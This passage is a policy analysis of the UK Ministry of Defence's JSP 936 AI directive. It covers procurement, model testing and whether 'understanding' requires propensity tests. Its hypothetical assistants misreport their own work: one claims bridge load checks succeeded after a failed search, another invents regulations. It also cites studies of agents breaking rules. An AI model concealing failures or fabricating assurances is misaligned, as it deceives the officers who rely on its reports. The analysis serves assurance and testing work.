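The directive does not contain enough practical help for a headquarters to set such limits on its agent or test an assistant for the faults described so far. The MOD planned to provide that help in Part 2 of the JSP. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook and opened a testing platform for suppliers, and each part of the ministry now reports annually on how responsibly it uses AI.

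### Part 2 and the two-year review

Several provisions of the directive depend on Part 2. Paragraph 86 refers staff to it for the ethical risk assessment, paragraph 90 for the framework that identifies novel or contentious uses, and paragraph 100 for the detailed duties of RAISOs. In the cover note of November 2024, the MOD wrote that it would develop Part 2 "over the course of 2024", although the year was nearly over. Until then, staff had five preliminary products, available only inside the ministry:

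- guidance on the role of the RAISO
- a template for model cards, with guidance
- a framework for managing AI's ethical risks
- sets of assurance questions, arranged by stage of the AI lifecycle
- a collection of case studies of good practice

The ministry intended to try these out on live projects and then combine them in a digital version of Part 2.

Part 2 now exists in some form. *Supporting Resources* gives its title as the "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit" and advises readers who want it to ask their contact at the ministry or Dstl. The title suggests that this version covers risk assessment but perhaps not everything on the list above. The page is undated, so the ministry may since have made the toolkit public.

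Paragraph 1 commits the ministry to reviewing the JSP at least every two years, so a review of version 1.1 is due by November 2026. Version 1.1 still appears to be the latest public version. The review need not produce a new one, but in October 2025 the ministry wrote that it would revise the policy as AI and its own understanding developed.

Teams working with language models can apply new guidance before JSP 936 is revised. Paragraph 25 requires organisations that develop capabilities using AI to review the latest government and commercial standards and guidance, and to consider applying them even where they are optional. This could include the civil guidance that recommends running the same prompt several times. But organisations only have to consider applying such guidance, so a team could read the advice, decide it had no time for repeated runs, and still comply.

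### The practitioner's handbook

The DAIC's AI Practitioner's Handbook is the nearest public equivalent to Part 2. According to Whittaker, it follows the stages of a system's life and treats assurance as a continuing review of risks and benefits. It sets out recommended activities, the evidence each requires and how to escalate problems. It also calls for business, technical and user roles to be represented, so that tests reflect both how a system works and how people will use it. Its material on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

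Besides model cards, which record a model's risks and limitations as well as its performance, Whittaker describes two other kinds of document. A system card describes the whole system and the environment around it, and data cards cover the data. (AI companies also use the term "system card", but for reports on their own models.)

For the assistant that answers questions about military regulations, the model card might record its score of 98 per cent, and the system card would describe the database it searches and the staff who rely on its answers. Either card could list the assistant's tendency to invent regulations under pressure as a limitation, but only if somebody had tested for it. Whittaker's account of the handbook mentions performance, risks and limitations, but not language models or tests of what a model tends to do. On that evidence, the templates let a team record such a tendency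 but don't require the team to test for it.

The cards would be especially useful when several units use the same model. A unit that received the regulations assistant from another could quickly learn about the invented citations from its card. The risk is that a completed card looks equally official whether its "limitations" box is based on a month of testing or a guess.

### The rules for bought models

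Suppose a brigade buys this assistant from a British company. The language model comes from an American developer, and the company has added a search program and a database of regulations. Five compulsory rules apply to the purchase.

| Paragraph | Rule |
|---|---|
| 198 | AI from outside must attract the same confidence that it meets the JSP as AI developed within or for the ministry |
| 200 | Ministry teams must require suppliers to demonstrate that they are competent to deliver products to a level of confidence that suits the use |
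| 201 | Ministry teams must require suppliers who use third-party software to argue convincingly that it has not undermined confidence in the AI |
| 166 | Before anyone re-uses an existing model, the risk owner must have enough information to understand the risk |
| 113 | The RAISO must be satisfied that AI developed outside the UK meets the ministry's policy |

Paragraph 198 requires equal confidence, but the evidence can differ. An in-house team could show how it chose its data and trained its model, whereas the brigade cannot obtain those records from the American developer. The ministry expects such gaps and warns that its teams may have to set up extra assurance capabilities to fill them. For the brigade, this means finding or paying for testers.

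The minister Luke Pollard gave the same rule to Parliament in October 2025, when an MP asked about testing and transparency requirements for private AI contracts. He replied that JSP 936 requires AI from outside the ministry to meet the same standards and give the same level of assurance as the ministry's own, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). This principle is sensible but hard to apply to a leading language model. The ministry has presumably never trained one of that size, so the brigade has no in-house example to show how much confidence is enough.

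Paragraph 201 lists applications, tools, libraries, frameworks and data as examples of third-party products that developers use. It does not list models, but paragraph 7 defines software broadly enough to include them. The British company should therefore have to explain why the American model does not weaken the case for its assistant. The developer's reputation and the model's use by thousands of businesses would be poor evidence of how well the model handles British military regulations.

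A better argument would describe tests of the finished assistant, including questions that no regulation answers. The company could also add ordinary software that blocks any answer citing a regulation that is not in the database. This check would still work if the developer replaced the model with a worse one, but it would miss a real regulation cited for a rule it does not contain. The ministry does not define a "compelling" argument, but paragraph 6 leaves risk owners to judge whether evidence is adequate. If the brigade bought access directly from the American developer, paragraph 201 would probably add little, because there would be no other company between them.

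The rules on known errors, in paragraphs 165 and 166, have a different weakness. As with bias, a developer can disclose only the faults it has found, and it has probably never tested the model on British military regulations. The British company is better placed to find such faults because it knows the database and the customers, but it also has a commercial reason not to look very hard.

Paragraph 166 offers some protection because it places the duty on the risk owner. A supplier's short list of errors does not meet that duty if the owner still cannot explain how the assistant is likely to fail. The owner could ask the supplier what tests it ran and what results would have counted as a failure. If the supplier did not test the assistant on unanswerable questions, the brigade would need to do so.

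Paragraph 113 appears in a part of the directive that is mostly about sharing AI with allies, but it covers any use of AI that is "non-UK developed", including AI that receives further training in Britain. It therefore applies to the assistant, even though the seller is British, and would apply to most of the best-known commercial language models. The RAISO, through delegated staff, must be satisfied that the model meets the ministry's ethical policy, and there must be a Statement of AI Ethics Assurance. This is stricter than the rule for British AI going abroad in paragraph 112, under which the RAISO should be satisfied only "as far as possible".

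It is unclear whether one statement could cover every use of a model or each use needs its own. A single statement would save a lot of work, but it could not show how the model behaves with a particular unit's documents. The delegated staff would also have to rely entirely on what the company supplied under paragraph 201 and what the brigade found, so flaws in either would weaken the statement.

### What the contract has to settle

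Most of this information reaches the ministry only if the contract requires it. Paragraph 203 recommends considering access to data, algorithms and models throughout a system's life when drawing up contracts. An American developer is unlikely to hand over its training data for one brigade's assistant. The brigade is more likely to get the right to test the model and publish the results within the ministry, advance notice of changes to the model, and a record of the questions and answers. Notice is especially useful because paragraph 181 requires staff to have procedures for keeping the AI's behaviour acceptable where they intend to modify it, and they could easily miss a supplier's update.

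*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that recent reforms have made British defence procurement faster without necessarily addressing the issues specific to AI, and recommends redesigning contracts around how AI works. Faster procurement makes the contract more important, because a team that leaves out testing rights may find it hard to add them later. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* points out that procurement rules often limit changes to a contract after its award.

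Hogan Lovells uses an invented product, Raven Assist, to illustrate the problem. The product sorts sensor data for analysts, and the supplier's terms prohibit using it to select or guide lethal force. At first, staff use it only for analysis, support work and training away from live operations. Then a contractor connects its output to another system, and the supplier learns that the output was one of several inputs to a decision about sending a drone. The customer points out that a person made the decision. The supplier replies that its restriction was meant to prevent use so close to lethal decisions.

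Under paragraph 58 of the directive, the change of use should already have prompted a fresh look at human control, but in the story nobody appears to notice the change until the supplier does. Hogan Lovells recommends technical controls, such as access permissions and audit logs, rather than relying on contract wording alone. Those controls would help the ministry as much as the supplier, since a risk owner who saw a newly connected system in the log would know that the old tests may no longer apply.

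A supplier's restrictions can also leave the ministry without the model. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, an article from the technology trade association techUK, discusses the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. By its account, the American military risked losing a system used across its operations, had no adequate substitute, and could not independently evaluate how the system behaved. The article concludes that a customer's control depends more on being able to evaluate a system in real conditions than on where the data is stored. This goes too far, because a test cannot restore access to a model that the supplier has switched off. But a customer that had kept its tests could use them to find out quickly whether a replacement was good enough.

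### The AI Model Arena

The ministry is also trying to test suppliers' models before it buys them. Its *Launching the AI Model Arena*, from November 2025, describes a platform on which suppliers can demonstrate up to 100 models at once on defence tasks. The DAIC developed it with the British company Advai and a government investment fund. The Arena scores the models' performance, reliability, robustness and security against defence requirements, including JSP 936. It went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells.

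*The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), published by Advai, describes the Arena's competitions. Each covers one task, such as detecting objects or retrieving information. Suppliers submit trained models, which all take identical tests. Advai defines reliability as consistent behaviour in normal conditions, robustness as consistent behaviour in unusual ones, and security as consistent behaviour under attack. Fawcett stresses that the tests are realistic scenarios and show how models fail as well as how often they succeed.

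This is closer to a test of tendencies than anything in the public accounts of the handbook. However, an assistant can be consistent and still faulty, for example if it invents a regulation every time an officer insists on one. The Arena would expose this fault only if its designers included that situation and counted an invented regulation as a failure. Neither the ministry nor Fawcett mentions such a test or uses the term "propensity".

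The tasks the ministry has made public also provide little evidence about language models. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, a notice of September 2026, invites suppliers to compete at recognising military objects for a swarm of drones. The first stage runs for less than four weeks. Suppliers who progress then work with military users on more representative data, and a third stage follows in early 2027. A tester can mark this kind of task against labelled pictures, but would find it much harder to mark a summary of 60 intelligence reports. Information retrieval is the more relevant of Fawcett's two examples, since a language model with a search program retrieves information.

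Ranking many models also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 90 per cent and each answers 200 questions. By luck alone, the best of them will typically score about 95 per cent, but on fresh questions it would fall back to about 90. The drone competition's later stages should help to correct this if they use new data. A brigade that read only the first leaderboard would be too confident in the winner, and could mistake the best model in the competition for one that is good enough.

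The ministry presents the Arena as an early filter, with more comprehensive testing to come before deployment. Under paragraph 175, when a system has performed well outside its final environment, staff must analyse, understand and mitigate the differences between the two settings. For the regulations assistant, those differences would include the brigade's own documents, the wording of its officers' questions and the pressure they work under. Hogan Lovells warns that testing before deployment cannot resolve problems that arise once staff have connected a tool to other systems and come to depend on it.

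In its July 2026 notice *Programme Frontier*, the Ministry of Defence announced a programme worth about £100 million to put the most capable AI to military use. The first contracts, worth about £8 million, are for cyber defence tools that operators can use within months. The provisional scoring criteria cover the reduction in cyber risk, readiness for deployment, understanding of defence, security, cost and British control. Bidders should also provide assurance that their tools will not harm current operations. None of the criteria covers how the underlying model tends to behave. The ministry may add such a test, since it planned to discuss the criteria with suppliers. JSP 936 applies in any case, but bidders prepare evidence for the criteria that are scored.

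### What the ministry's officers report

Paragraph 99 requires the executive board of each TLB to send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, with auditable evidence. The Ministry of Defence's October 2025 report on the first statements lists 17 organisations with a RAISO, including the Army and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some had built the directive into their existing checks, and a few had set up AI centres.

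The report also describes shortages of AI skills. The ministry needed to recruit experts, train some existing staff to a high level and teach everyone else the basics. In some cases, technical specialists supported RAISOs alongside their main jobs. This had worked well for selected projects, but the ministry recognised that it would need more structured support as the use of AI grew. It also expected more systems to move from research teams to operational units. Under paragraph 102, the receiving RAISO must understand and accept the risk when a system is transferred, so a shortage of specialists in those units could be serious.

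The ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. This is reasonable evidence that the governance structures exist but weaker evidence that they work, because the conclusion rests on organisations' self-reports. Paragraph 99 requires auditable evidence but does not name an auditor. The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which includes outside critics and had met ten times, reviews draft policies and case studies, but its role is advisory.

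A minority of organisations reported that they were not yet exploiting AI. That may be true of dedicated systems, but some of their staff probably use general writing assistants, which the directive does not cover for low-risk work. These organisations plan to adopt the DAIC's assurance guidance when they start using AI, but a use like the captain's planning brief could begin without anyone reporting it.

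The statements describe organisations, so a fault in one model could easily pass unnoticed. Suppose that 15 units use the same assistant and each finds two invented regulations in a year. No unit would think two mistakes worth reporting to a senior officer, so nobody would learn that there had been 30. The ministry's report recommends working-level Responsible AI Officers, who report AI incidents and pass on guidance, as a model for success. They might help, but they would have to treat a false citation as an incident, and somebody would have to add up the reports.

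Some organisations adapt the ministry's central assurance framework to their own work. The ministry favours this because it makes the checks more relevant and saves teams from adding them at the end. techUK (2026) sees a drawback in the wider arrangement because oversight is fragmented, often tied to particular uses, and has no single approved framework for models. The Navy and the Army will use a language model for different things, so they should not have to test it with the same questions. But if they test the same model without sharing the results, each may miss a fault the other has found.

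### Whether anyone can do the checking

The most direct study of these difficulties is Cockburn and Farrow's June 2026 paper. They identified their eight areas by working systematically through the directive's requirements. A PulseAugur summary written by a language model lists evidence management, human-AI interaction and ethical considerations among these areas. According to the summary, they concluded that the directive is a foundation, and that applying it well requires better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations.

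Their analysis started from the text, so it shows where teams are likely to struggle, not how often they have. But the ministry's own report started from what organisations were doing and also found gaps in skills, data management and governance, which makes it more likely that the problem is real.

Skills may be the hardest gap to close. At the time of publication, the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles (paragraph 182). Where staff lack the necessary competence, paragraph 186 requires outside support to supervise them and build their skills. The brigade could therefore have to hire a company to test its assistant. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, by the research centres CETaS (Alan Turing Institute) and CSEP (Imperial College London), identifies obstacles to that market's growth among both buyers and sellers.

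The brigade would also need to know which tests to request. A company hired to "assure" the assistant against the directive could reasonably test its accuracy, security and response to unexpected inputs, and report the results in the handbook's templates. Unless the brigade asked, the company might never measure how often the assistant invents a regulation when an officer presses it for one.

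## Whether "understood" behaviour requires propensity testing

The brigade would not have to think of that test itself if the directive required it. The directive does not mention propensity tests by name. The most likely source of a requirement for them is the ethical principle of understanding, which the MOD states in paragraph 49 and develops in paragraphs 59 to 65. Under this principle, "relevant individuals" must "appropriately" understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and the design of a system must explicitly include ways for them to do so. How much testing this requires depends on who must understand, what they must understand, and how well.

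### What people must understand, and how well

The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement uses "AI-enabled systems" for platforms, processes or systems of which AI forms some part. If an assistant plans convoy routes, the system includes the language model, the databases it searches and the staff procedure around it, and the output is the plan. A tendency is a property of the system and shows only across many outputs. A captain could fully understand one plan without knowing that the assistant leaves out bad news in one plan out of ten. The wording is therefore broad enough to include tendencies, but it also covers everything else about a system, so it cannot settle which facts matter.

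The relevant individuals are those who interact with the AI or its development. Under paragraph 61, staff must identify these groups and analyse what each does with the system to determine how much understanding that group needs. A footnote lists designers, operators, end users, regulators, civilians and allied forces as examples. The duty is procedural, but if the analysis finds that a commander needs to know how far to rely on a plan's statement that the bridges are strong enough, somebody has to find that out.

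"Appropriately" is the vaguest of the terms. Paragraph 61 sets the level of understanding at whatever is sufficient for responsible development and use, and paragraph 62 adds that not everyone needs to know every aspect of the design or operation. Under paragraph 64, staff must take account of security, privacy and intellectual property. Where these rule out full visibility, staff should find other ways to understand the system sufficiently. The ministry gives no examples, but testing the outputs is an obvious option for a commercial language model whose maker keeps its workings secret.

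The ministry says that understanding comes from a combination of transparency and explainability (paragraph 59), but concedes that it can be impossible to explain in human terms how a machine-learning system reached a particular decision (paragraph 60). It says "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", and that testing is therefore critically important. People may be unable to explain any single operation, but they can understand the overall level of risk and judge whether the system is worth using.

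This passage can support arguments both for and against requiring propensity testing. It mentions performance twice and never mentions tendencies, which suggests that performance tests are enough. But it also makes testing the substitute for explanation, so the tests have to cover whatever the risk depends on. If the danger lies in what a model does when its database fails, tests in which the database always worked provide no understanding of that danger. The paragraph doesn't use "must" or "should", so it is better evidence of what the ministry meant by understanding than of what it requires.

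Only paragraph 65 uses the words "behaviour" and "understood" together. It recommends that staff understand an AI's behaviour in the context of the whole "system of systems" where the AI interacts with other systems, particularly other AI. This recommendation would apply to a convoy assistant that passes its routes to a fuel-planning program. The paragraphs on interfaces (123) and training (129 and 130) also connect understanding with behaviour, but they aren't compulsory either. Paragraph 70, on harms, also makes the connection and is compulsory.

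The directive uses "behaviour" in two senses. In paragraphs 138 and 144, on software requirements, it means what engineers want the software to do. In paragraphs 28 and 91, it means what the AI actually does, including things nobody wanted. A team understands the assistant's behaviour in the first sense once it has shown that the assistant can plan a route. To understand it in the second sense, the team also has to know what else the assistant does while planning it. In paragraph 70, the word must have the second sense, because a strategy for dealing with harm would be of little use if it covered only what the designers intended.

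### The case for a narrow reading

On a narrow reading, people need to understand a system well enough for their own role, and performance tests supply the rest. A planner would need to know what the convoy assistant is for, when not to use it and how often its routes are wrong, but nobody would have to measure what else it tends to do.

The 2022 statement gives this reading good support. It says that understanding "may" include knowing a system's general characteristics, benefits and limitations, its purpose and proper environment, and its performance and potential "fail states". Whether someone needs to know how a system fails therefore depends on their role. One firm requirement is that the Ministry of Defence be able to verify that its systems "work as intended". A team could do this for the convoy assistant without testing what happens when a database search fails, unless its designers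 had recorded what they intended it to do in that case.

The AI ethics discussion cards, produced with Dstl, mostly suggest the same conclusion. *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development* focuses on explaining why a system behaves as it does, for example by showing which data influenced a recommendation. Where full transparency would give an operator too much to absorb, it proposes alternatives such as a summarised risk assessment. *How much understanding is sufficient?* defines appropriate understanding as the minimum each group needs to engage safely and ethically. Another card, *Measuring Reliability*, describes a suitable level of reliability in terms of performance thresholds that take account of the consequences of failure.

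The ministry's unpublished guidance may be more demanding, but the part that has become public is not. The card *How can the MOD AI Principles help me* reproduces five opening questions from Part 2 of JSP 936, which cover what a team wants to achieve, why it is using AI, who might be affected, where people will use the system and how it might fail. Under the last question, teams describe the possible consequences of human or technical failures, who would suffer them, how people might misuse the system, and the effect of not using it. A team could record a harmful tendency here, but nothing prompts it to look for one, and a team used to ordinary software would probably think of crashes and wrong answers. Part 2 also has a page of questions on each ethical principle, which might go further, but the card does not reproduce them.

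There is also a practical argument for the narrow reading. A duty to test performance ends when the system has met its targets, but a language model has countless tendencies, such as flattering users or preferring round numbers, and no one could finish measuring them all.

But parts of two cards are hard to fit into this reading. *How much understanding is sufficient?* lists what operators need, including a practical understanding of "system behaviours, fail states, and operational limits". It adds that each group should know enough to trust that its decisions rest on sufficient information. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?* describes the argument that people in war need to understand a system's dispositions, and claims that such concerns informed JSP 936. The examples it gives are the directive's rules on training, transparent design and continuous assessment. These don't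 fully support the claim, because a team could follow all of them without measuring a disposition.

The cards cannot settle the matter, because each carries a disclaimer that it is meant to stimulate discussion and does not replace the processes in JSP 936. They also simplify the policy. *What are the UK MOD AI Ethics Principles* describes reliable AI as performing as intended "in all circumstances", although paragraph 74 of the directive rules out that expectation.

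### The case for a wider reading

The argument for a wider duty depends more on compulsory rules elsewhere in the directive than on the principle itself, because staff would struggle to follow those rules without knowing how the AI behaves when something goes wrong.

| Paragraph | What staff must do | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Develop monitoring and mitigation strategies that include sufficient understanding of the AI's behaviour | Harms may arise |
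| 82 | Analyse the effects of reasonable failure modes, then reduce them by design or report them to the risk owner | Always |
| 91 | Take an operational system out of use until the right level of authority reviews it | Its behaviour falls outside acceptable bounds |
| 141 | Identify the hazards that the use of AI introduces | Always |
| 171 | Demonstrate safe behaviour | Inputs fall outside the operational design domain (ODD) |
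| 175 | Analyse, understand and mitigate the differences between the test and operational environments | Tests took place outside the final operational system |
| 191 | Analyse safety risks from the AI's development or behaviour and add them to the safety case | The AI has safety risks of its own |
| 209 | Assure the AI's behaviour | Staff can reasonably expect it to leave its ODD |

On the wider reading, these rules define what "appropriately understood" means. If a team needs to know how a system behaves before it can analyse its hazards or plan for its harms, people without that knowledge do not appropriately understand the system.

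The verbs in the table differ in strength. A team can analyse a failure mode, a hazard or a safety risk (paragraphs 82, 141 and 191) without running the system. Paragraph 171 requires a demonstration, which is much harder to do without running it. Because a language model's behaviour varies from run to run, the team has to repeat the situation and count how often the model behaves safely. This amounts to a propensity test, so paragraph 171 is the strongest argument for the wider reading.

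Paragraph 91 gives less support for requiring propensity testing than it first appears to. It requires staff to act when they find a system behaving outside acceptable bounds, but it does not require anyone to look for such behaviour. It also assumes that somebody has set the bounds and can tell when the system crosses them. A headquarters that never tested for a harmful tendency might never have to withdraw the system, because nobody would have found the behaviour that triggers the duty.

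The duties also have conditions. Paragraphs 171 and 209 apply only outside the ODD, and the team sets that boundary itself. Paragraph 70 applies only where harms may arise. Paragraph 141 covers only hazards that come from using AI, not those that already existed. Staff can also tailor requirements that they cannot meet.

### A plan that hides a failed step

Suppose a headquarters commissions the convoy assistant as a formal project, so that JSP 936 applies from the start. For each request, the assistant chooses a route, looks up each bridge on it in the engineers' database, compares the load limits with the heaviest vehicle and writes a plan. During one request, the connection drops and the database search returns an error. The assistant writes the plan anyway and ends it with "Load limits checked for all bridges."

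Concealment here means that the system's log records a step as failed while the plan gives it as successful, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Many of the plans and reports in the model's training text presumably end with a line like this, so the model is likely to finish the same way.

The sentence is harmful because it changes what the captain does next. If the plan had reported the failed search, she would have telephoned the engineers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) summarise a talk by Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He argued that efforts to reduce the risk from decision-support systems must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard their output. He was discussing systems that help to choose targets, but the argument applies equally well to a route. The captain has the authority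 to challenge the plan and an easy way to do it, but because of the false sentence she sees no reason to.

Performance tests are unlikely to find the problem. If the connection fails in 2 per cent of requests and the assistant hides the failure in 30 per cent of those cases, 0.6 per cent of plans contain a false report of a check. If nine routes in ten are safe for the convoy anyway, only 0.06 per cent of plans send a heavy vehicle onto a weak bridge. A tester who marks only the routes will therefore count about 90 per cent of the plans with false reports as correct. Even a tester who compares each plan with the log could miss the problem, because there is about a 30 per cent chance (0.994²⁰⁰) that 200 test plans under realistic conditions will contain no false reports. If the connection never fails in the laboratory, no false reports will appear there.

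On the narrow reading, the team seems to have done enough, because the assistant has met its target and the planners know its purpose, limits and error rate. But the narrow reading also requires each person to have the understanding that suits their role. The captain has to decide when to call the engineers, so she needs to know whether she can believe the last line of the plan. The role-based test, taken seriously, could therefore lead to the same result as the wider reading, at least in this case.

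The wider reading leads there more directly. An ordinary route-planning program that cannot reach its database will normally stop and display an error, because its programmer had to decide what should happen. If a language model instead confidently reports a check that never took place, it has introduced a hazard, so paragraph 141 applies. If the team's ODD covers only working connections, the error message is an input from outside it, and paragraph 171 requires a demonstration of safe behaviour. If the ODD includes lost connections, they are a realistic edge case that paragraph 170 requires the team to cover. If the test database was more dependable than the one in the field, paragraph 175 requires staff to understand and mitigate that difference between the two environments.

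### Whether the failure is "reasonable"

The duty in paragraph 82 covers only "reasonable failure modes", which the ministry does not define. The ministry uses similar wording for reasonably expected inputs (78), reasonable security threats (79) and reasonably expected excursions from the ODD (209). The phrase most naturally means failures that a competent team could foresee.

A dropped connection plainly qualifies as a failure mode, since an enemy will try to cause one. The false report seems to qualify too, because staff carry out the analysis to find out how a system might fail its users, and a part that works as built can still fail them. An engineer could object that a failure mode is a way for a component to break, whereas the model is working exactly as its training left it, but that definition seems too strict.

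A team also has good reason to foresee this failure. *AI for Military Decision Making*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can mislead users by fabricating justifications. Here, "Load limits checked" is a fabricated justification for the route. The warning is general and doesn't show how often any particular product does this, but a failure can be reasonable to consider even if it is rare. Inventing a check is also similar to inventing a source, which is already a well-known fault.

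What counts as reasonable also changes as people learn more. In November 2024, a team might reasonably have overlooked this failure in an assistant that uses tools. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, by December 2025 members of its ethics panel were asking for agentic AI to appear in its list of evolving risks.

The word "reasonable" would also keep a duty to measure tendencies from being endless. A team would not have to investigate a model's tendency to favour round numbers unless it could see how that might cause harm. It would have to consider whether the model falsely reports that checks are complete, because users depend on those reports. The list of tendencies to consider might still be long, but staff already make similar selections when analysing vehicle hazards.

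But accepting a behaviour as a failure mode does not automatically lead to a propensity test. Paragraph 82 requires staff to analyse the potential *effects* of the failure. A team could write that the captain might send a convoy over a weak bridge, judge this serious, and move on to preventing it without learning how often the assistant hides a failed search.

### Whether another method would do

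The ministry asks for prevention by design first. The team could add ordinary software that records whether each database search succeeded and prints the result at the top of the plan, where the model cannot alter it. The captain would then see "bridge search failed, 02:10" even if the plan below said the search had succeeded. This would satisfy paragraph 82 better than a propensity test, because it protects her every time, while a test only measures how often she is at risk. With the software in place, the rate at which the model hides failures would hardly matter.

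The same record would also help organisations track the many small actions that AI has informed and how people checked them, a question the panel raised in the December 2025 discussion. A status line on each plan would be a modest start.

This solution works only for steps that leave a record. Suppose the assistant must also read the last 12 patrol reports and avoid any road they describe as damaged. Software can record that all 12 reports went into the model's input, but not whether the model took account of each one. If the plan states "All patrol reports considered" and the route uses a road that the ninth report describes as damaged, the log will show no error. The problem may be worse with a bought product, because the supplier may not let customers see the individual steps.

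A person could check every route instead. That works if somebody has the time, but the purpose of buying such a system may be to reduce staff. One of the ethics cards, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, describes a system that would recommend decisions to commanders and free up several staff officer posts. Those officers might have noticed that nobody had read the ninth report. The headquarters could also limit the assistant's use under paragraph 75, for example by forbidding plans that depend on patrol reports, though this would make it less useful.

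Paragraph 82 requires staff to tell the risk owner about any risk that design cannot remove. This makes a propensity test difficult to avoid, because the ethical risk rating depends partly on how likely a harm is, and somebody therefore has to estimate how often the assistant ignores a report and claims to have considered it. They could guess, ask the supplier, or run tests and count. Under paragraph 87, the senior leaders responsible must keep adequate and proportionate evidence for their decisions on risk. A guess might be adequate for an assistant that books meeting rooms, but it is hard to see how it could be for one that sends heavy vehicles over bridges.

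The team could also count failures after the system enters service. A monitoring strategy under paragraph 70 might compare each plan with the reports behind it and find that three of 500 plans had ignored a report. This would produce the same sort of number as a propensity test, and under real conditions, but it would mean testing the system on the captain's convoys. Dstl's advice to try to make a system misbehave supports testing before the system enters service.

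### What the text compels, permits and leaves open

The principle of understanding does not by itself require a propensity test. Paragraph 61 requires a team to work out who needs to understand what, and the team can do that badly without breaking the rule. Under other compulsory rules, staff must analyse the convoy assistant's false report as a failure and a hazard, and must understand how the test database differs from the real one. If a lost connection lies outside the ODD, they must also demonstrate that the assistant responds safely, which for a language model means repeated trials. The ministry still sets no number of trials and no pass mark. Similarly, paragraph 69 requires an analysis of the model for bias but leaves the method to the team.

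The wording of JSP 936 does not call for propensity tests, but no provision prevents a team from running them. A team could treat such a test as part of the evidence for verification (paragraph 173), or as an alternative way to understand a model that its supplier keeps secret (paragraph 64). Paragraph 203 recommends that contracts address stakeholders' need to understand the AI, so the brigade that wanted to know how often its regulations assistant invents a source could rely on that paragraph to write the test into its contract.

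The largest gap concerns tendencies that involve no failure. Suppose the convoy assistant offers three routes and always ranks first the one the commander has already mentioned. All three are safe and meet the delivery time, so there is no failure mode to analyse, no hazard to report and no departure from the ODD. Paragraph 70 would apply only if somebody could identify a possible harm. Yet the commander believes the assistant has independently confirmed his judgement, when it has only repeated it. If the rules on failures and hazards do not cover this case, only the principle of understanding applies, and reasonable people could disagree about whether he understands the system "appropriately".

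The directive also sets no threshold for how often an unwanted behaviour may occur. If a team's test found that the assistant hid 30 per cent of failed searches, the team would have to decide for itself whether that was acceptable, preferably by setting bounds before seeing the result. Paragraph 91 could be enforced only once those bounds were set.

### Who decides

Under paragraph 21, staff should take policy questions to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU) and technical ones to the Defence AI Centre (DAIC). Propensity testing raises both kinds, because a team has to know what "appropriately understood" means as a matter of policy and, technically, how many trials would show how an assistant responds to a lost connection. The team might need answers from both bodies, but it might ask neither, because paragraph 21 uses only "should". The directive does not provide for publishing the answers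 or make them binding on other teams.

The risk owner will usually decide whether propensity testing is needed, though the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) can influence the decision. In its October 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence makes RAISOs responsible for having processes that demonstrate how their organisation has addressed each ethical principle. The Army's RAISO could therefore require propensity tests for every planning tool built on a language model while the Navy's required none, and both could defend their choice from the same text.

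The ministry may yet settle the matter. In December 2025 the head of the DAU told the ethics panel that the ministry was considering how to refresh its approach to AI and strengthen its policy on responsible use, partly because ChatGPT had appeared since the 2022 statement. Panel members asked for clearer definitions of AI, assurance and responsible AI, and for more explanation of what AI products can and cannot do. They also wanted more emphasis on ways for people to disagree with a machine, which a captain can hardly do if the plan hides the reason. The minutes record no proposal to redefine understanding. In its open letter of June 2026, the ministry promised to develop its legal and ethical framework for AI. It could resolve most of the doubt about the convoy assistant by adding one sentence that requires people who rely on a system to know how it behaves when part of its task fails.

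## What a propensity test would involve and what it could show

A headquarters could learn how its convoy assistant behaves after a failed database search by making the search fail many times and counting the false reports. In the earlier example, the assistant wrote "Load limits checked for all bridges" at the end of a plan after its search had returned an error. The experiment is not especially difficult to run, but it is harder to choose situations that resemble real use and to decide how much confidence to place in the count.

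### Designing the test

The team first has to define the behaviour precisely enough that two people reading the same plan would agree on whether it happened. The earlier definition of concealment, which compares the plan with the log, meets this standard, whereas "the assistant is dishonest" is too vague. The team must also decide how to count a plan that omits load limits. An omission is less harmful than a false assurance, because a careful captain may notice the gap, so the team might count the two separately.

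The team then writes scenarios in which the model has a real opportunity to behave properly. If the headquarters' template requires every plan to end with "Load limits checked", the assistant can hardly avoid a false report, and the result will reflect the template rather than the model. The scenarios should use requests from past exercises, the real database's error message, and the same model version and settings as the assistant in service. They should also vary anything that might change the behaviour, such as whether the search returns an error, an empty page or a record from 1994, and whether the officer is patient or wants the plan in ten minutes.

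For comparison, the team needs to run the test with a working search, because otherwise an assistant that always reported a failure would get a perfect score. The team also needs to show the model the log and ask whether the search succeeded. If the model nearly always answers correctly, its false reports do not come from an inability to read the log.

Asking the model questions cannot replace watching it work, however. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the two methods. In simulated security exercises, six of the seven models often went ahead with an attack that they described, when asked separately, as harmful to real people.

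The team runs each scenario several times, each in a new session, and then scores the results. Ordinary software can compare the log with a fixed status line, but a person or another model has to judge a plan written in free prose. *ScopeBench* (2026), a set of 30 security tasks for AI agents, combines both methods. An agent can reach the goal of each task only by breaking the stated rules, so reaching it proves a violation. If it does not, a second model reads the record and judges whether the agent broke the rules along the way. The convoy team could write a similar scenario in which the only route that meets the deadline uses a closed road.

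A model used as a judge makes mistakes too. If it wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest plans, 3,000 honest plans will produce 60 false alarms, which an officer could check in a day or two. False reports that the judge misses are more serious because nobody looks at them again. The team can estimate how many the judge misses by adding plans that contain known false reports and counting how many it flags.

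### From a count to a rate

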